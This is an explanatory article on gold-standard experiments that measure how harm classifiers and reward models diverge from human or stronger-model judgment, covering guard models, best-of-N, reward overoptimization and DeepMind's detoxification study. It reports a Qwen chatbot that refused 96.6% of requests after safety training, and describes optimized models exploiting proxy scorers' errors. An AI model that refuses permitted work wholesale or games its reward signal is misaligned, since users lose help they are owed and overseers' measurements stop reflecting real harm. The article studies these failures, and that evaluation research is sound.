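# Measuring the gap between harm classifiers and human judgment with gold-standard experiments

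## How an experiment compares a harm classifier with a gold standard

A harm classifier is a program that estimates whether a piece of text is harmful, for instance because it explains how to build a weapon or encourages suicide. Companies that run chatbots rely on such classifiers because they cannot pay people to read every answer. Developers also use the classifier's scores to train the chatbot until its answers score well, or to discard the answers that score badly. After either step, the classifier flags almost nothing as harmful. The remaining answers may be harmless, or they may be harmful in ways the classifier does not detect, and its score is the same in both cases. In a gold-standard experiment, researchers score the same outputs again using people or a stronger model, which they trust more than the classifier and which had no part in the training or filtering.

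### Guard models, filters and rewards

Many current harm classifiers are guard models, which are language models that developers have trained to label prompts or responses as safe or unsafe. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani et al., 2023) describes an early one from Meta. The model takes a list of harm categories, a conversation, and an instruction to judge either the user's messages or the assistant's. It returns "safe" or "unsafe" and, if unsafe, a line of codes for the violated categories. The verdict is the first thing the model writes, so the probability it assigns to "unsafe" at that point serves as a score between 0 and 1, and developers can choose the threshold for a flag. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* gives the template for Llama Guard 4, a later version with 14 categories that range from violent crimes to code interpreter abuse. Judging a response also requires the user's message,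 which provides context.

Other guard models take different inputs or use different labels. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents a model that takes the content and a policy in the developer's own words, and returns a conclusion with its reasoning. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard has a third label, "controversial", for content whose harmfulness depends on the context or on whose rules apply.

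The simplest use of a guard model is as a filter. Developers can place it before the chatbot to block unsafe prompts, or after it to block unsafe responses. NVIDIA's page for Llama Guard 4, which reproduces Meta's description, favours filtering responses because the chatbot may well answer an unsafe prompt safely, leaving nothing to block. Developers often combine filters with best-of-N sampling, which draws N responses to the same prompt and returns the one with the highest score. The score can come from the guard model itself or, as in the pipeline analysed in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026), from a separate model of response quality that ranks the responses the guard model has let through.

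The other use is as a reward in reinforcement learning, where the chatbot produces responses, a reward function scores each one, and the training algorithm adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring responses more likely. This training changes what the chatbot writes, whereas a filter only removes some of its output.

Both uses shift the distribution of outputs away from that of the original model, and researchers commonly measure the shift with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the average, over the optimized model's responses, of the logarithm of the probability that the optimized model gives a response divided by the probability that the original model gave it. It is zero when the two models respond identically and grows as the optimized one concentrates on responses that were rare before. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, fitted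 separate curves in KL divergence for best-of-N sampling and for reinforcement learning, and found that reinforcement learning needs a larger divergence for the same effect. KL divergence is therefore a poor way to compare the two methods' optimization pressure, meaning how hard each pushes outputs toward a high score. The pressure matters because a search for high-scoring responses does not distinguish between those that deserve the score and those that the classifier scores too generously.

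### The proxy, the gold standard and the truth

Every experiment of this kind involves three quantities. The first is the proxy classifier's score, which is used to train, select or filter the outputs. The second is the gold standard's verdict, which the experiment treats as the truth about harm and uses only for measurement, never for training or selection. The third is true harm, meaning whether a response really is harmful under the definition the researchers have adopted, and neither the classifier nor the gold standard measures it directly.

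In one such experiment, Alibaba's model group, Qwen (2025), trained a small chatbot, Qwen3-4B, using rewards from the guard model Qwen3Guard. The chatbot received one point if Qwen3Guard labelled both its reasoning and its answer safe, and nothing otherwise. The group kept Qwen3Guard out of the safety evaluation because a chatbot that had learned to exploit the guard model's errors would have scored well even if its responses were unsafe. Instead, the group measured safety with WildGuard, a guard model from a different group, and Qwen3-235B, a large general-purpose model instructed to act as a judge. Both are synthetic gold standards, meaning models used in place of people.

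Without its reasoning mode, the trained chatbot was rated safe in at least 99.7% of responses on both measures, but it achieved this by refusing 96.6% of requests, up from 12.9%. Qwen also tried a reward that gave credit for helpfulness and penalized refusals, which reduced refusals to 5.3%. The two gold standards then gave different results for the same responses. WildGuard classified 1.9% as unsafe, and Qwen3-235B classified 13.5% as unsafe.

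The two models' figures are 11.6 percentage points apart, so if both models applied the same definition of harm, at least one figure is wrong by 5.8 points or more. If their definitions differed, the figures may measure slightly different things. Qwen collected no human safety labels in this evaluation, and nothing in it shows which figure is better. Knowing how the models were developed doesn't help much in guessing. Qwen3-235B was the stricter judge, even though Qwen had used a version of it to help label the guard model's training data, which might have given the two models the same blind spots.

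Researchers measure the gap between the proxy and the gold standard by giving both the same outputs and comparing the rates. They can't measure the gap between the gold standard and the truth, because the experiment has no better instrument to check the gold standard against. Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto are unusually explicit about this limit. They judge safety with a classifier from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests, and response quality with a language model, and they state that they treat neither as ground truth. Most experimenters use "gold" for the instrument they can run, but *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) uses it only for the human preferences themselves, which nobody observes.

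Researchers can partly measure the second gap by having people label a sample of the outputs, although people also miss things and disagree. Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026) did this in *Jev-as-a-Reward*, after training chatbots against Jev, a commercial safety judge that returns the probability that a response is harmful. Their main gold standard was Qwen3Guard. Of 60 responses that Jev had confidently passed and Qwen3Guard had flagged as unsafe or controversial, the final human labels confirmed 13.3% as harmful. By that count, and by a similar one that excluded the controversial cases, the gold standard had overstated the harm that Jev missed by a factor of seven to nine. The sample is small, and the interval around the 13.3% runs from 5% to 23%. An overstatement this large doesn't require a bad gold standard, because ordinary error rates produce it when harm is rare.

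### Why a good gold standard overstates rare harm

Two numbers describe the errors of any classifier or human rater. Sensitivity is the share of truly harmful outputs that it flags; the rest are misses. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless outputs that it flags as harmful. (Machine-learning papers usually call sensitivity "recall", and statisticians often quote specificity, which is one minus the false-alarm rate.)

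Guard models are far from ideal on both sensitivity and false-alarm rate. Meta reports that Llama Guard 4, used as an output filter on English text, has a sensitivity of 69% and a false-alarm rate of 11%. *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) tested 14 guard models on 79,331 prompts and found sensitivities from 16% to 84%. The lowest figures are somewhat suspect, because most of the prompts got their "true" label from an older toxicity classifier's score, cut at 0.5. Sensitivity also depends heavily on how a model's "controversial" label is counted. A version of Qwen3Guard reached the top figure of 84% when "controversial" counted as unsafe, but only 47% when it counted as safe.

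Now take only the outputs that the proxy classifier passed as safe. Let *r* be the residual harm, the share of them that is truly harmful. Let *s* be the gold standard's sensitivity on these outputs and *f* its false-alarm rate on them. Harmful outputs make up a share *r* of the total, and the gold standard flags a fraction *s* of those, which contributes *s·r*. Harmless outputs make up the other 1 − *r*, and it flags a fraction *f* of those. The rate of harm that the gold standard reports is the sum:

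*g* = *s·r* + *f*·(1 − *r*)

The relation is an old one from medical screening, where a test's raw positive rate differs from the share of people who have the disease. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) derives it for language models that act as judges, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) states it in the same form.

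Suppose the proxy has passed 100,000 outputs, of which 100, or 0.1%, are harmful. A good gold standard, with a sensitivity of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 1%, flags 80 of the harmful outputs and 999 of the 99,900 harmless ones. That makes 1,079 flags, so the reported rate of harm is about 1.08%, about eleven times the true rate. Only 80 of the 1,079 flagged outputs, about 7%, are harmful.

False alarms keep the reported rate from falling below 1% in this example, however safe the outputs become, because *g* approaches *f* as *r* approaches zero. Progress near this floor is hard to see. A training method that halved the true rate from 0.1% to 0.05% would only move the reported rate from 1.08% to 1.04%. The gold standard overstates the true rate whenever *r* is below *f*/(1 − *s* + *f*), which is 4.8% here. Above that point, misses outnumber false alarms and the gold standard understates the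 true rate.

Both *s* and *f* depend on the set of outputs being classified, so we can't simply take them from a model card and correct for them. Meta's Llama Guard 3 had a false-alarm rate of 4.0% on the English response test listed in Microsoft Azure's *Llama Guard 3 8B*, but the comparison in Meta's figures for Llama Guard 4 implies a rate of about 14% for Llama Guard 3 on a different test. If very few of the outputs were harmful, that difference alone would raise the reported rate from about 4% to about 14%. Optimization makes the problem worse because it keeps changing the outputs.

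### Shared misses and the opposite error

The harmful outputs that pass a proxy classifier are the ones it misses, not a random sample of all harmful outputs. If the gold standard resembles the proxy, through similar training data or a similar definition of harm, it will tend to miss them too, and *s* on these outputs can be far below any published sensitivity figure. In the extreme case, the gold standard is the proxy itself with the same threshold. It then flags none of the outputs it already passed, so *s* and *f* are both zero, and *g* is zero whatever the value of *r*.

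Lee, Moon and colleagues measured a milder version of this effect before they trained anything. Jev confidently passed 30 of 267 responses that people had labelled harmful. Llama Guard 3, at a comparable level of confidence, passed 10.9% of the 267. If their errors had been independent, Llama Guard 3 would have passed about 3 of Jev's 30, but it passed 15, and WildGuard passed 16. An experimenter who put Llama Guard 3's overall rate into the formula would have been badly misled, because it missed 50% of the responses that mattered. Thirty cases are too few to measure the size of the effect precisely, but chance is unlikely to explain a jump from 3 to 15.

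The table applies the formula to four invented cases.

| True residual harm *r* | Sensitivity *s* | False-alarm rate *f* | Reported harm *g* | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 80% | 1% | 1.08% | 7% |
| 0.05% | 80% | 1% | 1.04% | 4% |
| 2% | 5% | 0.1% | 0.20% | 51% |
| 4.9% | 20% | 0.1% | 1.08% | 91% |

In the third row, the gold standard misses nearly all the harm that the proxy misses and detects a tenth of the actual harm. A result of zero from such a gold standard would be even less informative. *Catching One in Five* (2026), which examines a model judge for automated transaction agents, concludes that without independent human labels, a judge's rate of 0% puts no limit on the true rate.

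The gold standards in the first and last rows both give a rate of 1.08%, but the true rates differ by a factor of about fifty. People could tell the two cases apart by reading a sample of the flagged outputs, since 7% of them are harmful in one row and 91% in the other. That check would not reveal how much harm there is, because it misses harmful outputs that were not flagged, which make up four-fifths of the harmful outputs in the last row. To find these, or to estimate *s* and solve the formula for *r*, people have to read outputs that both the proxy and the gold standard classified as safe.

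## A large reward model standing in for human raters: OpenAI's 2022 experiment

Having people read outputs that no classifier has flagged is slow and expensive, especially when researchers want to follow a model through training instead of checking it once. In 2022 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI wanted to plot how response quality changes as a model is optimized harder for a high score from an imperfect reward model. Neighbouring points on such a curve differ only slightly, so each point needs many human judgments, and fitting a formula needs many points. They replaced the human raters with a large reward model and defined its scores as the truth. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* measured general response quality, not harm, but later work with synthetic gold standards followed its approach.

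### How the experiment worked

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a number that estimates how much people would like the response. Developers train it on comparisons in which a person marked the better of two responses to the same prompt. They then use its score as the reward in reinforcement learning. OpenAI had built a reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) for InstructGPT, its early model for following instructions. Gao, Schulman and Hilton used this reward model as their gold standard.

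The researchers also needed proxies that were imperfect in a controlled way. A language model wrote pairs of responses to the same prompts, and the gold model scored them. The higher-scoring response in each pair counted as the preferred one, so the gold model's scores replaced the human judgments used in ordinary training. Of the 100,000 resulting comparisons, the researchers set aside 10% for testing and used the other 90,000 to train smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, to predict which response the gold model would score higher.

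The researchers then optimized the responses of a 1.2-billion-parameter language model against each proxy, using best-of-N sampling in some runs and reinforcement learning in others. They tracked the average proxy and gold scores throughout. They set both to zero for the original model and expressed the gold score in units of its own standard deviation.

At first both scores rose. With further optimization, the gold score levelled off and then fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. The researchers called this overoptimization and linked it to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. With larger proxies, the gold score peaked higher. Training the proxies on more comparisons also helped, although with fewer than about 2,000 no proxy did much better than chance. When the researchers optimized a 6-billion-parameter language model instead,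 it gained less because it started from better responses, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

The paper's appendix shows the responses selected for one riddle, "What is full of holes but still holds water?", as N grows. With a 12-million-parameter proxy, the best of 10 responses was the right answer, "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was about a tornado, and it had a higher proxy score of 0.90 but a gold score of −0.34. At N = 30,000, the selected response was a remark about potholes damaging vehicles. Its gold score was 0.55, so the gold standard ranked a wrong answer above the right one, though the researchers caution that scores for single questions are noisy.

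### The two fitted laws

Both laws give the average gold score *R* as a function of *d*, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized model and the original. For best-of-N sampling, Gao, Schulman and Hilton found:

*R*(*d*) = *d*·(α − β·*d*)

For reinforcement learning, they found:

*R*(*d*) = *d*·(α − β·log *d*)

Each method needs its own fitted values of the constants α and β. Roughly, α sets how fast quality improves at first and β sets how fast the gains erode. Larger proxies had a smaller β. The reinforcement learning formula breaks down very close to *d* = 0, where its slope is infinite.

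By calculus, the best-of-N curve peaks at *d* = α/2β, with a gold score of α²/4β, and returns to zero at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at *d* = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of its peak. Beyond these zero points, the optimized responses have lower gold scores than the original model's, even though their proxy scores are higher than ever.

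For best-of-N sampling, the researchers could calculate the KL divergence from N alone:

KL = log N − (N − 1)/N

This formula can be derived by ranking all the responses that the original model could give to a prompt by their proxy score. A response's position in the ranking, *u*, runs from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. The original model's responses are spread evenly over *u*, and if no two responses tie, the best of N draws has the density N·*u*^(N−1). The logarithm of the probability ratio is therefore log N + (N − 1)·log *u*. The average of log *u* over the winning responses is −1/N, so the KL divergence is log N − (N − 1)/N. For N = 1,000, this is 6.91 − 0.999, or about 5.9 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Reaching 10 nats takes an N of 60,000.

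The most convincing part of the experiment is the test of the best-of-N formula. The researchers chose the formula when they had data only up to N = 1,000. They then extended the sampling to N = 60,000, and the gold scores followed the formula's prediction well. They had tried a number of formulas before choosing, so a good fit to the original data alone would have been weaker evidence. The reinforcement learning formula had no equivalent test. They also looked for a formula for the proxy score but found none that fitted satisfactorily.

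Independent, normally distributed noise in the proxies' scores can't explain the fall in the gold score. If a proxy's score were the gold score plus such noise, selecting for a high proxy score would still raise the gold score, only more slowly, because some of the selected responses would owe their high scores partly to lucky noise. The researchers mainly attribute the decline to responses that drift away from the kind the proxy learned from. For example, a proxy that has learned to favour longer answers keeps rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping.

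### What the researchers said it leaves out

The main limitation, according to Gao, Schulman and Hilton, is that their setup captures the mismatch between the proxy and the labels, but not between the labels and what people actually want. Human labellers sometimes pick a response that only looks right, and a reward model can learn the same mistake from them.

They also warned that the results might not transfer to real settings because reward models are substantially correlated with one another. Their proxies had the same GPT-3 architecture as the gold model and were trained on its labels, so a proxy could learn a flaw in the gold model. Optimization that exploited the flaw would then raise both models' scores. With people as the gold standard, quality could start to fall earlier than the synthetic curves suggest. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*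 (2025) raises the same concern about synthetic settings, but notes that human evaluation is too slow to supply scores during training.

The researchers also thought their models were too weak to actively manipulate a proxy and expected that the laws might not hold for models that could, a caveat that has become more important since 2022.

### The 2026 re-examination

The 2022 experiment varied the number of comparisons without finding a clean law for it. Ali Aouad, Aymane El Gadarri and Vivek Farias of MIT proposed one in September 2026, in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. Their theory treats optimization as choosing among candidates whose gold scores follow a bell curve, with only the results of M comparisons as a guide. If K is the KL divergence allowed, the best achievable gain in gold score grows roughly as:

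√min{log M, K}

The smaller of the two quantities sets the limit. Allowing a KL divergence far above log M therefore gains nothing and risks overoptimization.

They tested the dependence on M using Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward, a gold standard more than ten times the size of OpenAI's, and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from Alibaba's Qwen3 family. A fixed language model answered each of 1,000 prompts 600 times, which gave up to 300,000 comparisons. The researchers then recorded the highest gold score each proxy reached on 128 new prompts, with N up to 8,192. A method that reweights the sampled responses to imitate reinforcement learning gave similar results.

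For the smallest proxy, with noise-free labels and best-of-N sampling, four candidate formulas fitted the peak gold score as follows. *R*² is the share of variation a formula accounts for.

| Peak gold score grows with | *R*² |
|---|---|
| √log M | 0.992 |
| log M | 0.990 |
| √M | 0.803 |
| M | 0.571 |

The top two formulas are hard to tell apart because √log M rises only from 2.5 to 3.6 as M rises from 600 to 300,000, and over that short range it is almost a straight-line function of log M. The researchers' tests found no significant difference between the two for the 0.6-billion proxy. The tests favoured √log M for the two larger proxies when the labels were noise-free. The steeply diminishing return on extra comparisons is much better established than the exact formula.

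The re-examination also looked at label noise. In the 2022 labels, the response with the higher gold score always won, however small its lead. People are less consistent, so the MIT researchers ran a second version in which they drew each label at random from the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of paired comparisons. In this model, a response that leads by Δ points wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−Δ)), so a one-point lead wins 73% of the time. The random draws changed 33.6% of the labels. The curve kept its shape, but the fit became looser. For the 0.6-billion proxy under best-of-N sampling, *R*² fell to 0.951, and log M did slightly better at 0.954. They tested the 4-billion proxy only without noise.

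Noise of this kind is fairly harmless because the errors are independent and a large dataset averages them out, but a large dataset doesn't average out a misconception that many labellers share. The noise also affected only the labels used to train the proxies. The gold scores used to measure the outcome were still correct by definition, so these runs can't show what happens when the gold standard is wrong.

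### What has replaced the 2022 setup

The constants fitted in 2022 describe GPT-3 models and are now of historical interest. The finding that the gold score rises and then falls has held up better. The 2026 survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* describes this pattern as remarkably consistent across alignment methods and model sizes. Newer experiments use much stronger models as the gold standard, and some no longer train the proxy on the gold model's labels.

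Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, applied the earlier design to creative writing. For the gold standard, they trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on pairs of Reddit stories, treating the story with more votes as better. It agreed with the votes on 79% of pairs it had not seen. They trained smaller Qwen3 judges on its labels, then used the judges' feedback to train story-writing models. By the gold standard, judges that answered directly usually produced better story-writing models than judges that reasoned first. The gold standard also answered directly, which makes the result a little suspicious. When the researchers showed 80 pairs of stories to another judge, it preferred the story from the model trained with a direct-answer judge in 42, about what chance would give. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the best-rated version of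 the model trained with a direct-answer judge opened with the same line. The gold standard compared two stories for one prompt at a time, so it could not detect repetition across prompts.

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) used a proxy that had not learned from the gold standard. They trained Qwen3-8B on medical questions, with GPT-4o mini as the proxy, checking each response against a list of criteria. Every 20 training steps, GPT-4o mini and the gold standard, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much, graded Qwen's answers to a separate set of hard medical questions. The score from Claude peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the score from GPT-4o mini kept rising to 72%.

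The researchers argue that a constant bias in the gold standard would move its whole curve up or down, but couldn't make it fall while the proxy's curve rose. Similarly for harm, if the gold standard's sensitivity *s* and false-alarm rate *f* in the previous section's formula stay fixed, and *s* is larger than *f*, the reported rate *g* can rise only if the true rate *r* does. The trend in *g* would then be more trustworthy than its level. But as Yang and colleagues acknowledge, the argument fails if the gold standard's errors change as the model changes, and training against a proxy could easily change them.

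Even a synthetic gold standard can now be too expensive to use at every training step. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) averaged the results from three frontier models, which they called "golden verifiers" but described as imperfect. Grading 1,000 medical tasks cost $133.20 with one of these, Claude Opus 4.6, and $0.45 with Gemma 4 26B, one of the cheap models they used for training. The judge that agreed most with the golden verifiers did not reliably train the best model. Two human experts checked 50 of Claude's verdicts and found no errors, but 50 is too few to rule out an error rate of several percent. Such an error rate may be tolerable for comparing the quality of two models' answers, but it is far too high for determining whether 0.1% of the answers are dangerous.

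### From quality scores to rare harm

In the 2022 experiment, a proxy's errors were failures to learn the gold model's preferences, so a larger proxy or more comparisons brought it closer to the gold standard. A harm classifier usually has its own training data and definition of harm. Making it larger may only make it apply that definition more consistently, so there is no reason to expect the smooth improvement with size that OpenAI found. The measured gap can also be too small, because separately trained guard models may miss the same harmful responses, as Lee and colleagues found with Jev, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard.

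Harm verdicts are also nearly binary, which can make the KL formula overestimate the divergence. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula, log N − (N − 1)/N, is only an upper bound on the KL divergence. In their example, a model has two equally likely responses, one good and one bad. When N is large, best-of-N sampling almost always returns the good one. The KL divergence never exceeds log 2, or about 0.69 nats, but the formula grows without limit as N increases.

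The same thing happens with a guard model that returns only "safe" or "unsafe". If it passes 90% of the responses to a prompt, and best-of-N sampling picks at random among those that pass, the KL divergence can't exceed −log 0.9, or about 0.11 nats. The formula gives 5.9 nats at N = 1,000. For that prompt, the residual harm is the same at N = 2 as at N = 60,000, because a random choice among passed responses doesn't favour harmful or harmless ones. Across many prompts, residual harm can still rise with N, because a larger sample is more likely to include a passing response when such responses are rare. Ranking by the guard model's probability makes the selection favour extreme scores again. At large N, the choice may then be between harm probabilities of 0.0003 and 0.0001, a difference that could easily have nothing to do with harm.

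The most serious problem is that an average can hide changes in rare but dangerous responses. Suppose that 5,000 of a chatbot's 100,000 responses are mildly abusive and another 100 give usable instructions for a weapon. Training removes 4,900 of the abusive responses and none of the dangerous ones. The share of safe responses rises from 94.9% to 99.8%, even when measured by a gold standard that made no errors. If further training then doubled the dangerous responses to 200, the share would fall to 99.7%. That drop would be practically invisible on a plot of average scores.

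Tetteh and Fleming (2026) measured the same effect in simulated robots. In *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, they tested policies that were supposed to keep the average safety cost of an episode below 25. One training method averaged 19 on a navigation task, but its worst 10% of episodes averaged 139. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) similarly argues that, in safety training for language models, a limit on the expected cost is often inadequate when rare, severe outcomes matter.

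Looking at the worst tenth would help with the robots but not much with the chatbot. The chatbot's worst tenth contains 10,000 responses, and only 300 of them (3%) are harmful even after the dangerous ones have doubled. To isolate the dangerous responses, the tail would have to cover only about 0.2% of the output, and researchers might as well count those responses directly.

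## Human raters as the gold standard: DeepMind's detoxification study

Counting rare harm directly requires people to read outputs. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, reduced a language model's automatic toxicity scores almost to zero and then asked people to rate the resulting outputs.

DeepMind's researchers defined toxicity as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language likely to make someone leave a discussion. They took the definition from the Perspective API, an online service run by Google's subsidiary Jigsaw. The service gives any short text a toxicity score between 0 and 1. News publishers used it to moderate comments, and researchers had adopted it as the standard measure of toxicity in language models.

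### How DeepMind lowered the scores

The model had 1.4 billion parameters and was not a chatbot. Given the opening of a text, it wrote a continuation. The researchers tried three ways of making the continuations less toxic, separately and in combination:

- **Filtering the training data.** They scored the model's training documents with Perspective and trained new versions only on those below a threshold. The strictest threshold, 0.05, left 22% of the documents.
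- **Filtering the output.** A separate classifier, built on Google's language model BERT, scored each continuation. If the score was below 0.01, the system returned the continuation; otherwise it drew another, up to K = 4. If all four failed, it returned the one with the lowest score. This is best-of-N sampling with an N of 4 and an early stop.
- **Steering.** A method called PPLM adjusted the model's internal state during writing, in a direction that a small toxicity classifier rated as less toxic.

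Welbl and colleagues also used Perspective for the automatic measurement, so the same classifier filtered the training data and scored the models trained on it. They chose Perspective for this filter because it most closely matched the automatic evaluation. For the output filter, they used BERT to avoid having Perspective in both roles, but the separation was only partial, because BERT and the PPLM classifier were both trained on toxicity-labeled comments published by Jigsaw.

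The human raters also worked from a slightly adapted version of Perspective's annotation instructions. Because the study used one definition of toxicity throughout, a disagreement between the raters and Perspective is more likely to be an error than a difference in meaning. But harms outside that definition, such as false medical information, didn't count at any stage.

For the automatic test, the researchers used RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of 100,000 sentence openings from the web, and generated 25 continuations of each prompt. The "probability of toxicity" is the share of prompts for which at least one of the 25 continuations scored above 0.5. The researchers also tested the model without any prompt.

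| Version of the model | No prompt | Non-toxic prompts | Toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.16 | 0.44 | 0.87 |
| Strictest training filter | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.41 |
| Output filter | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| Both filters | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| Both filters and steering | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.08 |

The figures in the first column give the chance that at least one of 25 continuations scores above 0.5, so the rates for single continuations are much lower. Without a prompt, every continuation comes from the same distribution, so if a share *p* of them scores above 0.5, the figure is 1 − (1 − *p*)²⁵. A value of 0.16 means that about 0.7% of continuations scored above 0.5, and 0.01 means about 0.04%. In a summary on DeepMind's website, Welbl and colleagues wrote that the zero suggested they had "exhausted this metric".

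### How people rated the remaining text

For each version of the model in the human study, the researchers selected 300 continuations and showed each one, with its prompt, to at least three people from a pool of 49. The raters judged whether the continuation added to any toxicity in the prompt, and answered "very toxic", "toxic", "not toxic" or "not sure". The researchers dropped the "not sure" answers, counted both toxic labels as 1 and "not toxic" as 0, and averaged the scores. The human score is therefore a share of votes, so a text that one of three raters found toxic counts as one third instead of the zero it would get under a majority vote.

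A random sample of 300 would have contained very few texts with high Perspective scores, so Welbl and colleagues used stratified sampling to include more of them. They sorted the continuations into four bands by score and took 35% of the sample from the band below 0.25, 35% from 0.25 to 0.5, and 15% from each of the two bands above 0.5. They then weighted the ratings to correct for the over-sampling. The score used for sorting covered the prompt and the continuation together, so a harmless continuation of an abusive prompt could fall in a high band.

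To protect the raters, the researchers limited texts scoring above 0.5 to 30% of the sample. Even so, 62% of the raters reported at some point that the task affected their well-being more negatively than similar work without toxic text. With both filters and steering, the limit hardly affected the highest score band, because only three texts were left in it.

To measure how well the raters agreed, the researchers used Krippendorff's alpha:

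α = 1 − *D*ₒ/*D*ₑ

Here *D*ₒ is the average disagreement between people who rated the same text, and *D*ₑ is the average disagreement between labels drawn at random from the whole set. Alpha is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance. For the original model, alpha was 0.49, so the raters disagreed about half as much as they would by chance. For example, if 20% of all labels were "toxic", two random labels would differ 32% of the time, and two raters of the same text would differ about 16% of the time.

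That level of agreement was similar to the level in earlier studies of toxicity. Raters disagreed partly because the instructions did not specify whether sarcasm, quotations or neutral reports of violence should count as toxic. For example, one text reported that people had heard a fatal motorbike accident from more than 1.5 kilometres away. Three raters called it not toxic, two were unsure and two called it toxic.

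### Most of the remaining flags were false alarms

As the researchers applied stronger detoxification methods, the average human and Perspective toxicity scores fell together, so the methods worked by human judgment too. Ranking the versions by Perspective score alone would have put them in mostly the right order.

Perspective's scores for single texts were much less reliable. For the original model, people largely agreed with scores above 0.75. After strong detoxification, texts in that range still averaged around 0.85 on Perspective, but their average human score was near zero, and most were false alarms. Among texts from a version with both filters, Perspective gave 0.81 to an advertisement for music software called "Idiot B+", 0.90 to a description of a beer brewed with fennel pollen, and 0.95 to a course for double bass players.

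Words for minority groups were common among the flagged texts. The word "gay" appeared in 0.7% of the original model's continuations and in 4.1% of those that scored above 0.5. With the strictest training filter, the 4.1% rose to 30.2%. One of the researchers read a random 50 of these and judged 32% to be false alarms, 34% unclear and 34% toxic. One person's reading of 50 texts is weak evidence, but it suggests that the 30.2% is a poor measure of false alarms.

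False alarms could have become the majority of high scores without Perspective getting any worse. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues point out in *Bye Bye Perspective API* (2026) that Jigsaw normalized the scores on data that were half toxic and half harmless. If the scores were accurate probabilities for such data, a toxic text would be about 5.7 times as likely as a harmless one to score 0.85 (0.85 divided by 0.15). If only 1% of a model's outputs are toxic, the odds that a text with this score is toxic are then 5.7 to 99, or a probability of about 5%. This can't be the full explanation, because people largely agreed with the high scores for the original model, whose output was also mostly harmless.

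The output filter probably contributed too. Most texts that passed it had a BERT score below 0.01, so the two classifiers often gave opposite results on texts with a Perspective score above 0.75. In those cases, the raters mostly judged the text non-toxic, in line with its BERT score.

Filtering also seems to have made Perspective less informative. Welbl and colleagues calculated rank correlations with the human scores, where 1 means that a classifier puts the texts in the same order as people do and 0 means no relation. With the strictest training filter, Perspective's correlation fell from 0.49 to 0.30. BERT wasn't used in that filter, and its correlation fell only from 0.59 to 0.54. This looks like the effect of optimizing against a classifier, but the output filter doesn't fit the pattern, because it used BERT, whose correlation was 0.62, while Perspective's fell to 0.35. With about 300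 texts per version, differences of less than 0.1 may be due to chance.

False alarms in the training filter also affected what the model learned. The researchers measured this with the model's loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability it assigns to each token (a word or part of a word) of real text. The strictest filter increased the loss on every group of text they compared, but more for tweets in African-American English than for tweets in what they call White-aligned English, and more for text about actresses than for text about actors.

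Loss is a poor check on an output filter, however, as Welbl and colleagues proved. Suppose the filter accepts every text with a probability of at least ε. Filtering multiplies the probability of a text by its chance of acceptance and divides it by the overall acceptance rate, which is at most 1. The new probability is therefore at least ε times the old one, and for a text of *n* tokens the loss per token rises by at most:

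−(ln ε)/*n*

If a filter rejected all but one in 100 million of a model's texts about actresses, the model would almost never write about them, but its loss on a 500-token text would rise by at most 0.04.

### What 300 ratings could not detect

The study's lowest human scores come from a comparison of dialects. Welbl and colleagues used tweets in the two dialects as prompts and collected ratings of 100 continuations for each combination of model and dialect. The automatic figures below are again the share of prompts with at least one of 25 continuations scoring above 0.5. The human figures are average scores, with standard errors after the ± sign.

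| Version | Prompts | Automatic | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | African-American English | 0.72 | 0.11 ± 0.04 |
| Original | White-aligned English | 0.59 | 0.10 ± 0.02 |
| Strictest training filter | African-American English | 0.22 | 0.02 ± 0.03 |
| Strictest training filter | White-aligned English | 0.14 | 0.04 ± 0.04 |

After filtering, the human score for African-American English was 0.02, with a standard error of 0.03. A conventional 95% interval runs from zero, the lowest possible score, to about 0.08, so the result is consistent both with no remaining toxicity and with a score not far below the original model's 0.11. The drop from 0.11 to 0.02 is 1.8 standard errors, just short of the usual threshold for significance. Rater error could account for the whole 0.02, since raters who called 2% of harmless texts toxic would produce the same average.

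Welbl and colleagues had too few human ratings to support their conclusion that people, unlike the automatic scores, found similar levels of toxicity for the two dialects. If all prompts were equally risky, the automatic figures of 0.22 and 0.14 would correspond to about 1.0% and 0.6% of single continuations being scored toxic. The study could not have detected a gap of 0.4 percentage points, because the standard error of the difference between the two human scores is 0.05, or five percentage points.

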